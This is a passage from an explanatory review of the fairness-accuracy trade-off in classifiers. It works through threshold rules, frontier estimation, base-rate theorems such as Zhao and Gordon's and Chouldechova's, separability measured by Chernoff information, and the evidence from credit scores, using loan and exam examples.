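where η now depends on the features alone. When the features show that someone is certainly in group A, q is 1 and the threshold is 1/2 + λ, exactly as before. When they give no clue, q is 1/2 and the threshold stays at 1/2. Wilms and Heitz give an example of a trained model that had no access to the protected attribute and still ended up applying different thresholds to the two groups, because other features gave membership away. Leaving group out of the inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that a fairness-trained model holds everyone to the same standard. If the features reveal group only imperfectly, it can also make the best achievable trade-off worse.

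### How the spread of probabilities affects the exchange

Closing the same gap in approval rates can reduce accuracy by very different amounts in two populations. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) calculates how much accuracy a lender regains by starting from the fairest thresholds and then allowing a larger gap. As the thresholds move back towards 1/2, some decisions revert to their original outcomes, and each one that does reduces the expected number of errors by |2η − 1|. The accuracy regained therefore depends on how many people have probabilities η between the old and new thresholds, and on how far those probabilities are from 1/2.

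Suppose the fairest threshold for group B is 0.2. If 100 people in that group have η = 0.25, refusing them instead of accepting them avoids 50 expected errors. If they have η = 0.45, it avoids only 10. Sakata and Fukuchi call the exchange more efficient when probabilities cluster near the fairest threshold, because a small sacrifice of fairness then gains a lot of accuracy. This clustering helps someone moving away from parity, but someone moving towards it adds those 50 expected errors in the last step.

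Sakata and Fukuchi used the result to design a training method that transforms the features so that the estimated probabilities move closer to the fairest threshold while still predicting the labels well. On Adult, COMPAS and two image datasets, the method achieved a better overall trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than applying group thresholds to an ordinary model. No transformation of the features can beat the true frontier, because any rule that uses the transformed features is also a rule based on the original ones. The gains must therefore have come from moving models that were below the frontier closer to it.

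### Estimating the frontier from data

In practice, someone has to estimate η. The simplest approach is to train a model that outputs probabilities, try many pairs of thresholds on test data, and keep the pairs that no other pair beats on both accuracy and fairness. Wilms and Heitz point out that knowing how η is distributed within each group is enough to find the frontier. That distribution should be much easier to estimate than an accurate η for every combination of features. In an artificial population with known distributions, they tried 1,000 thresholds per group, each as either a lower or an upper cutoff, and compared the resulting four million rules.

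A frontier estimated from a sample can be wrong by more than the effect under study. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) shows two trade-off curves for COMPAS that look quite different, even though they come from testing the same model on different samples. A reader who compared only the curves would conclude that one method was better than the other.

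Taufiq and colleagues therefore put a confidence band around the curve. They first train a single neural network that takes λ as an extra input. They train it on many values of λ, so a user can later set λ and get roughly the model that separate training with that value would have produced. Training this network took about 105 minutes in their experiments, while the usual approach required training 40 models at about 100 minutes each.

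The second step uses data on people held out from training to find, for any level of accuracy, a range for the smallest achievable unfairness. The upper end of the range is reliable however badly the network was trained. If a model is shown to be 80 percent accurate with a gap of no more than 10 points, the smallest achievable gap at that accuracy can't be larger than 10 points. The lower end is harder to establish, because a better model that nobody has trained may exist. Taufiq and colleagues train a few more models, usually two, and move the lower end down if any of them beats the original network. This check is sensible, but it relies on an assumption about untested models, so the lower end isn't guaranteed.

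The bands can be wide. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the formulas they use, gives a margin of about 4.3 percentage points either way, at 95 percent confidence, for accuracy measured on 1,000 people. This margin is larger than most of the losses in the benchmark studies. Their other formulas can give narrower margins, and so would a larger sample. Fallah and colleagues, who study linear predictions, found that the distance between estimated and true points on the frontier shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes roughly four times as much data.

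Even with this uncertainty, the curves clearly differed between datasets. Near-perfect fairness required giving up much less accuracy on Jigsaw, a text dataset, than on COMPAS. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the smallest achievable gap in positive predictions rose sharply once accuracy passed 90 percent. The bands also showed which methods could have been fairer without losing accuracy, or more accurate without losing fairness. About 45 percent of the results from adversarial training fell outside the band on the worse side, compared with 3 percent for the best competing fairness method.

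These curves describe what neural networks trained in a particular way can achieve. A frontier for all possible classifiers may be out of reach for any model that people know how to train. Taufiq and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested on the Adult dataset reached one such theoretical frontier.

Sharma and colleagues estimate the frontier for all classifiers that may use group membership. Their method takes a list of people's groups and probability scores, with the scores standing in for η. It needs no features and trains no new classifier. It splits the list in two and uses the first part to estimate the size of each group and, for equal opportunity, how many people in each have positive labels. From these estimates it calculates the thresholds for any chosen λ. The method then applies the thresholds to the second part and adds up the expected errors. For example, approving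 someone with a score of 0.7 counts as 0.3 of an error. It also calculates the gap between groups from these scores.

The method finds the λ that produces a particular gap by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For demographic parity, that range runs from zero to the share of the larger group. In the loan example, the upper limit is 0.5. At that value, the thresholds would be 1 for group A and 0 for group B, which would reverse the original gap by refusing everyone in group A and approving everyone in group B. The λ for exact parity must therefore be below 0.5.

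Sharma and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities, on images with scores averaged from many people's labels, and on the Adult dataset with scores from a logistic regression. In each case, the estimated frontier had lower error than competing fairness methods at the same level of fairness, except for one method that computes a different and looser limit.

The method depends on accurate scores. If a model gives a score of 0.9 to a group of people but only 80 percent of them repay, the calculation counts one error in ten approvals when there will be two, and the frontier looks better than it is. The mathematical guarantees assume exact scores, but the Adult scores were a model's estimates. The Adult curve lies beyond what other methods achieved, but that doesn't prove it is the true limit.

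Economists have developed formal tests for similar frontiers. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) provides a test of whether a less discriminatory alternative to an existing algorithm exists, a question that can arise in discrimination lawsuits. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends such analysis to data like a lender's, where outcomes are known only for approved applicants.

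### What "inherent" means here

Menon and Williamson describe the trade-off they measure as inherent to the problem rather than to the technique used to solve it. The derivation supports this, because it doesn't depend on whether a developer adjusts the data, the training or the final decisions. Wilms and Heitz prove that one frontier limits all three approaches. If accuracy is the only goal, the distribution of people and labels, the features available, the fairness criterion and the tolerance determine the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

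If the lender in the worked example obtained features that predicted every recorded outcome, equal opportunity would no longer reduce accuracy, down from a reduction of 3.4 points. Demographic parity would reduce accuracy by 10 points instead of 5, because closing the gap between 500 approvals in group A and 300 in group B would require changing 200 correct decisions. Even with this larger reduction, the rule that satisfies parity would be 90 percent accurate, up from 80 percent.

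The distribution includes the labels as recorded, so η is the probability that a person is recorded as repaying. If the records understate how often people in group B repay, η is too low for them, and the calculated loss of accuracy is a loss of agreement with those records.

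## Differences in base rates

The full frontier depends on every applicant's probability of repaying, which nobody knows exactly. But the two groups' base rates, which anyone can calculate from a dataset, are enough to show that some errors are unavoidable under demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon proved in 2019 that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

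### The theorem and its proof

Write b_A and b_B for the base rates, and Err_A and Err_B for the error rates. The theorem is

Err_A + Err_B ≥ |b_A − b_B|

The first step of the proof concerns a single group. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants in group B are recorded as repaying and the lender approves 400. At least 100 of those approvals must be wrong, because only 300 people could be approved correctly. In general, the number of approvals minus the number of repayers equals the number of wrong approvals minus the number of wrong refusals. That difference can't be larger than the total number of wrong decisions. If s_A and s_B are the approval rates, then

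|b_A − s_A| ≤ Err_A and |b_B − s_B| ≤ Err_B

Under demographic parity, both groups have the same approval rate, s. The second step uses the triangle inequality, which here means that the distance between two numbers is never more than the distance travelled by going through a third:

|b_A − b_B| ≤ |b_A − s| + |s − b_B| ≤ Err_A + Err_B

The bound holds for any features, model or training method, so neither more data nor a better algorithm can lower it. The bound also implies that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the base-rate gap. If the lender allows the approval rates to differ by up to d, the same argument gives a lower bound of |b_A − b_B| − d.

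Zhao and Gordon focused on methods that re-encode people's features to hide their group. If the encoding hides group completely, every classifier that relies on it satisfies demographic parity, so the theorem applies to all of them. They proved that the better an encoding hides group, the higher the minimum. In a 2022 version of the paper, they extended the bound to more than two groups, where they compute it by solving a linear program.

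### The bound in the loan population

With perfect prediction, the lender would approve the 500 recorded repayers in group A and the 300 in group B, which demographic parity rules out. The base rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percent. The lender can choose how many people to approve in each group:

| Approved in each group | Errors in A | Errors in B | Sum of error rates | Accuracy |
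| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 200 | 0 | 20% | 90% |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 90% |
| 500 | 0 | 200 | 20% | 90% |
| 600 | 100 | 300 | 40% | 80% |

Approving 500 people in each group means lending to 200 recorded defaulters in group B. Accuracy falls from 100 to 90 percent, and the error rates add up to exactly the minimum. Approving any other equal number from each group, down to 300, gives the same accuracy but changes which people are misclassified. With 300 approvals in each group, the lender turns away 200 good payers in group A and makes no bad loans.

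The groups here are the same size. If group A had 1,800 applicants and group B had 200, and the base rates were unchanged, the lender could approve half of each group and make only 40 errors among 2,000 people. Accuracy would be 98 percent, although the lender would be wrong about 20 percent of group B. In general, the lowest overall error rate the theorem allows is the base-rate gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population. Zhao and Gordon add the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size because overall accuracy can be high even when a classifier does badly on a minority.

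### Base rates in real datasets

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists base rates and group sizes for seven datasets that fairness researchers often use. The last two columns below come from applying the theorem to those figures.

| Dataset and positive label | Groups | Base rates | Minimum sum of error rates | Minimum overall error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
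| Adult: income above $50,000 | Men, women | 31.25%, 11.36% | 19.9% | 6.4% |
| Adult: income above $50,000 | Married, not married | 44.51%, 6.68% | 37.8% | 18.2% |
| COMPAS: no recorded reoffence | White, Black | 60.91%, 47.69% | 13.2% | 5.3% |
| Crime: low rate of violent crime | White, other | 73.35%, 18.05% | 55.3% | 23.2% |
| Folktables: employed | White, other | 56.88%, 50.48% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
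| German Credit: good risk | Over 25, 25 or under | 72.84%, 57.89% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
| NIH chest images: disease present | Men, women | 41.12%, 39.81% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Fitzpatrick17k: skin condition present | Light skin, dark skin | 28.26%, 18.97% | 9.3% | 1.3% |

For Adult, if a classifier predicts high incomes equally often for men and women, its error rates for the two groups must sum to at least 0.199. Dividing the same people by marital status nearly doubles this minimum, even though the labels don't change. For the chest images, the theorem's minimum is almost zero.

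### Why the minimum is not the cost

The theorem gives only a minimum number of errors for the fair classifier. An ordinary classifier may already make more errors than that, so the minimum doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring fairness.

Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult is an example. In their version of the data, the base rates of men and women differ by 19.7 points. They trained a neural network in the ordinary way and then with adversarial training on its internal features. The table shows the ordinary network and two strengths of the adversarial penalty. The minimum is the base-rate gap minus the remaining gap in positive predictions.

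| Training | Gap in positive predictions | Minimum sum of error rates | Actual sum | Overall error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 18.9 points | 0.8% | 27.5% | 15.7% |
| Adversarial, weaker penalty | 3.2 points | 16.5% | 29.5% | 16.6% |
| Adversarial, stronger penalty | 2.8 points | 16.9% | 36.0% | 20.1% |

The ordinary network's error rates add up to 27.5 percent, above the 19.7 percent minimum under exact parity. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that satisfies parity and makes fewer errors than this network.

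The minimum is also a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. With the weaker penalty, the minimum rises by almost 16 points, but the actual sum rises by only 2. With the stronger penalty, the minimum hardly changes, but the actual sum rises by another 6.5 points, probably mostly because of the training method. Zhao and Gordon correctly describe the results as consistent with their theory, but any results above the minimum would be.

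Demographic parity can hold without any loss of accuracy even when base rates differ. Suppose the lender's features divide each group of 1,000 applicants into two halves. In group A, the halves repay with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In group B, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.05. The base rates are still 50 and 30 percent, but the most accurate rule approves the better half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. Its error rates are 20 percent in group A and 25 percent in group B. They sum to 45 percent, more than twice the 20 percent minimum for any rule that satisfies demographic parity with these base rates.

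The same base rates led to a loss of 5 points of accuracy with the four risk levels used earlier to calculate the frontier. With perfect prediction, the loss is 10 points. The loss equals the whole minimum error only with perfect prediction, because the unconstrained classifier then makes no errors.

### Criteria that allow perfect prediction

A perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and accuracy parity, because it makes no errors in either group and so has a true positive rate of 100 percent in both. Different base rates alone therefore can't force a classifier to make errors in order to meet any of these criteria.

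Equalized odds lets approval rates differ, but only to a limited extent. Since the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) are the same in both groups, approval rates can differ only because one group contains more repayers:

gap in approval rates = gap in base rates × |TPR − FPR|

In the earlier example of equalized odds, the TPR was 80 percent and the FPR was 10 percent. The gap in approval rates was 14 points, which is the 20-point gap in base rates multiplied by 0.7, the difference between the TPR and the FPR. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) proved in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that under equalized odds the gap in approval rates never exceeds the gap in base rates. They also found that the gap in error rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of repayers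 refused). In the example, that is 20 points times 0.1, or 2 points.

The formula for approval rates also shows that a lender can satisfy equalized odds and demographic parity together only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. In the second case, repayers are no more likely than defaulters to get a loan. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates this with an invented bank. A third of its 6,000 experienced workers repay their mortgages, compared with a tenth of its 2,000 younger workers. The bank satisfies both criteria by selecting 30 percent of repayers and 30 percent of defaulters in each group, which is no better than choosing at random. Its decisions are correct for 59 percent of applicants, whereas rejecting everyone would be correct for 72.5 percent.

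Bargh and colleagues recommend checking for unequal base rates before relying on demographic parity. Many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity, partly because it doesn't require reliable labels.

Real features don't predict repayment perfectly, so enforcing equalized odds or equal opportunity can also reduce accuracy when base rates differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50 and 30 percent and a risk score that means the same thing in both groups. At any common threshold, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate. Lowering the other group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to the same level, 26.9 percent, and reduces overall accuracy from 75.1 to 72.9 percent.

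Better features can remove this kind of loss. Hardt and colleagues note that equalized odds becomes easier to satisfy as the predictor becomes more accurate. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, conclude from several studies that criteria based on error rates often reduce accuracy little or not at all, while demographic parity tends to reduce it. But equal opportunity lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in the example with four risk levels.

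### Conflicts between fairness criteria

Two other well-known theorems also assume unequal base rates, but they concern conflicts between fairness criteria. Both are relevant to a dispute about COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend.

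Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the second fact makes something like the first unavoidable. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of people rated high risk who go on to reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders rated low risk, and b the base rate of reoffending. The number of false positives equals the number of true positives times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the number of people who don't reoffend gives

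FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value, their false positive rates and false negative rates can't both be equal unless prediction is perfect. In Chouldechova's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a recorded reoffence. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal across the two groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

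Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Their first criterion, calibration, requires scores to match actual frequencies within each group, so that 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 have positive labels. The second requires people with positive labels to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people with negative labels. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

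A few lines of algebra explain why. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate:

b × y + (1 − b) × x = b, and therefore (1 − b) × x = b × (1 − y)

If two groups have different base rates but the same x and y, the second equation can hold in both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means prediction is perfect. The four risk levels used earlier are calibrated by construction, and they give repayers an average score of 0.77 in group A and 0.58 in group B.

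Neither theorem shows that a fair classifier must be less accurate than an unfair one. A court can choose equal error rates or equal predictive values, and the accuracy lost depends on which it chooses and how well the features predict reoffending. But requiring several criteria at once can substantially reduce accuracy. Chouldechova calculated that keeping PPV equal while equalising false positive rates would mean rating about 70 percent of Black reoffenders as low risk.

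Perfect prediction would resolve these conflicts, but it would not reconcile demographic parity with unequal base rates. Approximate fairness may also be easier to achieve than the theorems suggest. Dai and Xiao cite a study of 18 real datasets in which Bell and colleagues found many models that nearly satisfied several of the conflicting criteria at once. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that near-perfect fairness on all three of their criteria still requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so such findings depend on how much unfairness people will tolerate.

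### Where the recorded gap comes from

These base rates are all shares of recorded labels. For COMPAS, the labels cover only the reoffending that police detected. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from the other, the recorded 12-point gap differs from the true one.

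If the records list some of group B's repayers as defaulters, some of the 200 "errors" under demographic parity in the loan population would be correct decisions. Zhao and Gordon's proof uses only the size of the recorded gap, so it gives the same minimum error whether or not the records are right. We can't tell from the base rates where the gap came from, so we also can't tell whether the lender would lose money or only make decisions that match its records less often.

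## Features that say less about one group

Equal opportunity can reduce accuracy when a lender's features predict repayment better in one group of loan applicants than in the other, even if both groups repay at the same rate and every recorded label is correct. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) trace the trade-off to differences in "separability", meaning how well the features can tell positives from negatives within a group.

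Their model has two levels, an idea from a 2016 paper by Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. The "construct space" contains what a decision-maker would like to know, such as a student's true ability. The "observed space" contains what the decision-maker can measure, such as an exam score. The measurement may be noisier for one group. For example, Liang, Lu and Mu suggest in *Algorithm Design* (2021) that hospitals may keep more accurate records on rich patients than on poor ones.

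Dutta and colleagues assume that the labels are the same at both levels and that, with perfect access to the construct space, the most accurate classifier would satisfy equal opportunity. Any trade-off in their model therefore has to come from the measurement. They don't test whether these assumptions hold in the real world.

### An exam that works less well for one group

In the paper's main example, two groups take an exam. Half of each group is qualified, so the base rates are equal. Scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group 1, unqualified people score 0 on average and qualified people score 4. In group 0, the averages are 1 and 4, so the two curves overlap more.

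The most accurate cut-off is halfway between the averages, at 2 for group 1 and 2.5 for group 0. In group 1, the cut-off leaves 2.3 percent of qualified people below it and 2.3 percent of unqualified people above it. In group 0, both figures are 6.7 percent.

These cut-offs accept exactly half of each group, so demographic parity holds with no loss of accuracy. Equal opportunity fails by 4.4 percentage points. By contrast, with perfect prediction and unequal base rates, demographic parity reduced accuracy and equal opportunity did not.

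Qualified people have the same spread of scores in both groups, so equalising the misses with cut-offs requires using the same one for everyone. The table shows three ways to do that. Each pair of figures lists group 0 first, and the last column assumes groups of equal size.

| Cut-offs | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Error rate | Overall error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
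| 2.5 and 2 (most accurate) | 6.7%, 2.3% | 6.7%, 2.3% | 6.7%, 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 2 and 2 | 2.3%, 2.3% | 15.9%, 2.3% | 9.1%, 2.3% | 5.7% |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 6.7%, 6.7% | 6.7%, 0.6% | 6.7%, 3.7% | 5.2% |
| 2.32 and 2.32 | 4.6%, 4.6% | 9.3%, 1.0% | 7.0%, 2.8% | 4.9% |

Lowering group 0's cut-off to 2 gives its qualified members the same chance of being accepted as group 1's, but raises the group's error rate from 6.7 to 9.1 percent. Raising group 1's cut-off instead lowers overall accuracy less, but it rejects more of group 1's qualified members and helps nobody in group 0. Dutta and colleagues note that people often see this as harming the better-off group, so they also study changing only group 0's cut-off. The solution that raises the overall error rate least, by about 0.4 points, moves both cut-offs.

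The labels in this example are correct, so the extra errors are real, and an employer who lowers group 0's cut-off hires more unqualified people. But group 0 has as many qualified members as group 1, and a better exam would remove the problem.

Equalized odds, which covers both kinds of error, reduces accuracy more here, because no rule based on this exam can get group 0's error rate below 6.7 percent. The most accurate way to satisfy it is to make group 1's results as bad as group 0's, for instance by reversing 4.6 percent of the decisions about group 1 at random. This raises the overall error rate by 2.2 points with no benefit to group 0.

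Liang and colleagues reach a similar general conclusion when fairness means equal error rates. If an algorithm is allowed to use group membership, then at every point on the fairness-accuracy frontier, the group with the higher error rate already has the lowest rate it can get. The algorithm can therefore narrow the gap only by making more mistakes about the other group.

If the algorithm is not allowed to use group membership, narrowing the gap in error rates between two groups can require more errors for both. Liang and colleagues call the inputs "group-skewed" when one group has the lower error rate even under the rule that is best for the other. The exam is an example, because the best cut-off for group 0, 2.5, still gives group 1 a lower error rate. Applying any other rule to everyone would raise group 0's error rate, so the gap can shrink only if group 1's error rate rises by more.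 Liang and colleagues take no position on whether narrowing the gap this way is desirable.

### Chernoff information

Dutta and colleagues measure separability with Chernoff information, which the statistician Herman Chernoff introduced in 1952. Write P₀(x) for the share of negatives in a group who have features x, and P₁(x) for the share of positives. Then

C(P₀, P₁) = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u

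where the sum runs over all values of x and the minimum is over u between 0 and 1. The sum measures overlap. It equals 1 if positives and negatives look exactly alike, and approaches 0 as they become easier to tell apart. Taking the negative logarithm gives a number that starts at 0 and grows with separability. For two bell curves with the same variance, the formula reduces to

C = (distance between the averages)² / (8 × variance)

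This gives 16/8 = 2 for group 1 in the exam example and 9/8 = 1.125 for group 0.

The error rate of the most accurate classifier can't be higher than e^(−C), where C is the Chernoff information. This limit is 13.5 percent for group 1 and 32.5 percent for group 0. The actual rates are 2.3 and 6.7 percent, so Chernoff information ranks the groups correctly but gives a poor estimate of their error rates. Dutta and colleagues use it because exact error rates are hard to analyze mathematically.

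Their Theorem 1 concerns error exponents, which are roughly the negative logarithms of error rates, so a higher exponent means fewer errors. They assume that each group has as many positives as negatives. If the two groups have the same Chernoff information, the most accurate classifiers for each group already have equal exponents for misses, so equal opportunity does not reduce accuracy. If the Chernoff information differs, equalising the exponents for misses always makes the classifier less accurate for at least one group.

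Lowering a group's cut-off makes misses rarer and false positives more common, so the exponent for misses rises and the exponent for false positives falls. The larger error dominates the total, so the best cut-off is where the two exponents are equal, and their shared value there is the group's Chernoff information. Groups with different Chernoff information therefore have different exponents for misses at their best cut-offs, and equalizing those exponents requires at least one group to move away from its best cut-off. When group 0's cut-off drops to 2, its exponent for misses rises from 1.125 to 2, but its exponent for false positives falls to 0.5.

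The theorem doesn't carry over exactly to ordinary error rates. Suppose that in each group half the people are qualified and the only feature is a pass or fail on a test:

| | Qualified people who pass | Unqualified people who pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 0 | 90% | 2% |
| Group 1 | 98% | 10% |

The most accurate rule accepts everyone who passes, and it misclassifies 6 percent of each group. The groups are mirror images, so they have the same Chernoff information. Yet the rule rejects 10 percent of qualified people in group 0 and 2 percent in group 1, and correcting this difference would reduce accuracy.

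Groups can also differ in separability without equal opportunity reducing accuracy. This would happen if 95 percent of qualified people passed in both groups. In the exam example, the theorem matches ordinary error rates because the two kinds of error are equally common within each group. When one kind of error is much more common than the other, a difference in separability is only a rough sign that equal opportunity will reduce accuracy.

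### Evidence from schools and credit files

Some researchers attribute the trade-off to noisier measurement of disadvantaged groups. Cooper and Abrams objected in 2021 that these researchers rarely, if ever, support the explanation with data, but there is now some evidence for it.

In *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that a bigger difference in Chernoff information between groups went with a steeper trade-off in simulations with bell curves. For real data, they trained a neural network to estimate how much more common each combination of features is among positives than among negatives, and calculated Chernoff information from those estimates. On six numerical features of the Adult dataset, men and women differed little in separability, and the trade-off was nearly flat.

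They also used the High School Longitudinal Study, a survey of American students, to predict who would score in the top half in mathematics. The difference in separability between the two groups (white and Asian students, and everyone else) was larger than in Adult, and the trade-off was steeper. Two datasets aren't enough to establish a pattern, and the theory assumes equal numbers of positives and negatives, which is far from true of Adult.

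*Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* is mainly about adding random noise to features to protect people's privacy. In some simulations, the noise reduced separability faster in the better-served group, which flattened the trade-off. A flat trade-off can therefore be a bad sign, because the features may have become uninformative about everyone.

The best evidence about real decisions comes from lending. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson used the credit records of 50 million Americans to test how well a common credit score predicts default. Among mortgage applicants, the score's AUC was 7 to 9 percent lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others. Nobody can observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether those applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

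Blattner and Nelson then looked for the cause of the gap. Training a separate model for each group, or giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training, barely reduced it, even with advanced models that used hundreds of features. The contents of the credit files mattered more. Some files are "thin", with only a few loans or a few years of history. Differences in thinness, past defaults and variety of loans explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson attribute it partly to differences in how lenders report defaults, so some of the gap may come from problems with the labels.

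A noisy score hurts good borrowers in particular. A lender gives less weight to a score it knows is unreliable and relies more on the average risk of similar applicants, so someone safer than average has no way to prove it. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. In their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise would cut the gap in approval rates by about half, with no change in anyone's risk of default. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders would otherwise turn away even though lending to them makes economic sense.

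This is a simulation that assumes default risk and noise both follow bell curves. But if it is roughly right, better data would make lending both more equal and more accurate.

### What the data fix and what the model adds

A developer who finds that a model works badly for one group needs to know whether the cause is the data or the model. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, propose a way to separate the two. "Aleatoric" discrimination is fixed by the data, and they measure it by the best accuracy that any classifier could achieve under a given fairness requirement. "Epistemic" discrimination is due to the model, and they measure it by how far the model's accuracy falls short of that limit. If one group's records have many gaps, collecting data will help more than using a more complex model, but more data won't fix the problem if the model is the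 wrong kind for that group.

To find the limit, Wang and colleagues describe a classifier by its rates of correct and incorrect decisions in each group. If every combination of rates were possible, fairness would never conflict with accuracy. When they calculated the limit without restricting the combinations, it was close to 100 percent accuracy at every level of fairness. But features that don't separate people well rule out most combinations. If the features carry no information, a classifier has to accept qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

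In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out how to tell whether one source of information is good enough to replace another. Wang and colleagues use his results to determine which combinations the features allow. Their algorithm finds the best combination and checks whether it breaks one of Blackwell's conditions. If it does, the algorithm adds that condition and tries again. The result is an upper limit on the best possible accuracy, and any trained model gives a lower limit. The true frontier lies between the two, so it is known more precisely when they are close.

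Wang and colleagues compared five fairness interventions with this limit on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and the high-school survey, using equalized odds as the criterion. The best two came close to the limit on all four datasets. The data therefore account for most of the accuracy that a good intervention loses on these datasets, and the researchers see little point in developing further methods for them.

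However, they trained each model on a whole dataset and tested it on cases from the same dataset. This removes the errors caused by small samples, so the shortfall is likely to be larger for a developer who has to predict new cases.

Wang and colleagues also deliberately made one group's features less informative. In Adult, they erased each of a woman's features with a probability of 10, 50 or 70 percent, and each of a man's with a probability of 10 percent. They did the same to Black and white defendants in COMPAS, then filled every gap with that feature's most common value. The labels and base rates stayed the same, so any change had to come from the features.

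As more data were missing from women's records, the best achievable accuracy fell, and so did the accuracy of a leading fairness intervention. Part of this drop would occur without a fairness criterion, because missing data make predictions about women less accurate. Fairness adds to the loss by requiring the model to perform similarly for men.

The experiment also shows that whether a loss is attributed to the data or the model depends on where the analysis starts. Filling a gap with the most common value erases the record that a value was missing. A model with that record could do better, so some of the loss that Wang and colleagues attribute to the data comes from how they prepared it.

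### When another feature helps

If poor separability is the problem, an obvious remedy is to collect more features. Dutta and colleagues' Theorem 3 gives the condition under which this works. A new feature X′ increases a group's Chernoff information if and only if it carries information about the label Y that the existing features X do not, or in symbols

I(X′; Y | X) > 0

where I is the mutual information between X′ and Y among people who have the same X.

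A letter grade calculated from the exam score fails this test, however well it predicts who is qualified, because anyone with the score could work out the grade. A feature can also pass the test without predicting anything by itself. For example, the version of the exam someone took may be unrelated to ability, but if one version was harder, knowing the version makes the score more informative.

In Dutta and colleagues' example, group 0 takes a second test, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2. The standard deviation is again 1, and the noise is independent of the exam's. The squared distances between the averages add up, so Chernoff information rises from 9/8 to (9 + 1)/8 = 1.25. The group's lowest possible error rate falls from 6.7 to 5.7 percent.

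Equal opportunity also reduces accuracy by less than before. If group 1's rule stays the same, matching its miss rate now gives group 0 an error rate of 7.3 percent instead of 9.1. The resulting increase in group 0's error rate falls from 2.4 percentage points to 1.6. To eliminate that increase, the second test would have to separate qualified from unqualified people by about 2.6 standard deviations, almost as well as the original exam does.

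Some people propose the opposite remedy, dropping a feature that works badly for one group. Liang and colleagues cite research showing that scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, predict the later grades of rich students better than those of poor students. They study a regulator who controls an algorithm's inputs while someone else designs the algorithm purely for accuracy. If the algorithm may use group membership, every regulator, however much they value fairness, does better by making any other relevant feature less detailed than by banning it. If the algorithm may not use group membership, a complete ban can be best for some regulators.

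### Who has to supply the data

Collecting more features burdens the people who have to provide them. Cooper and Abrams object that data collection is often a form of surveillance, and that in the United States it has fallen most heavily on groups such as Black activists, Muslims and immigrants. Methods that gather extra features only about the disadvantaged group would make its members give up more privacy to fix a problem they didn't cause. Some people also risk more than others by answering the same question, such as transgender people, who may face discrimination when they disclose their gender identity.

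Dutta and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection. They agree that surveilling whole populations without consent may well be unfair, but they are concerned with people who apply for a job or a loan, or who visit a doctor. These people, they say, want something from the institution and often want to tell it more. A job applicant would rather have an interview than be rejected based on a résumé, and a patient in pain would rather have more tests than be sent home. Dutta and colleagues add that an institution can always collect the extra features from everyone.

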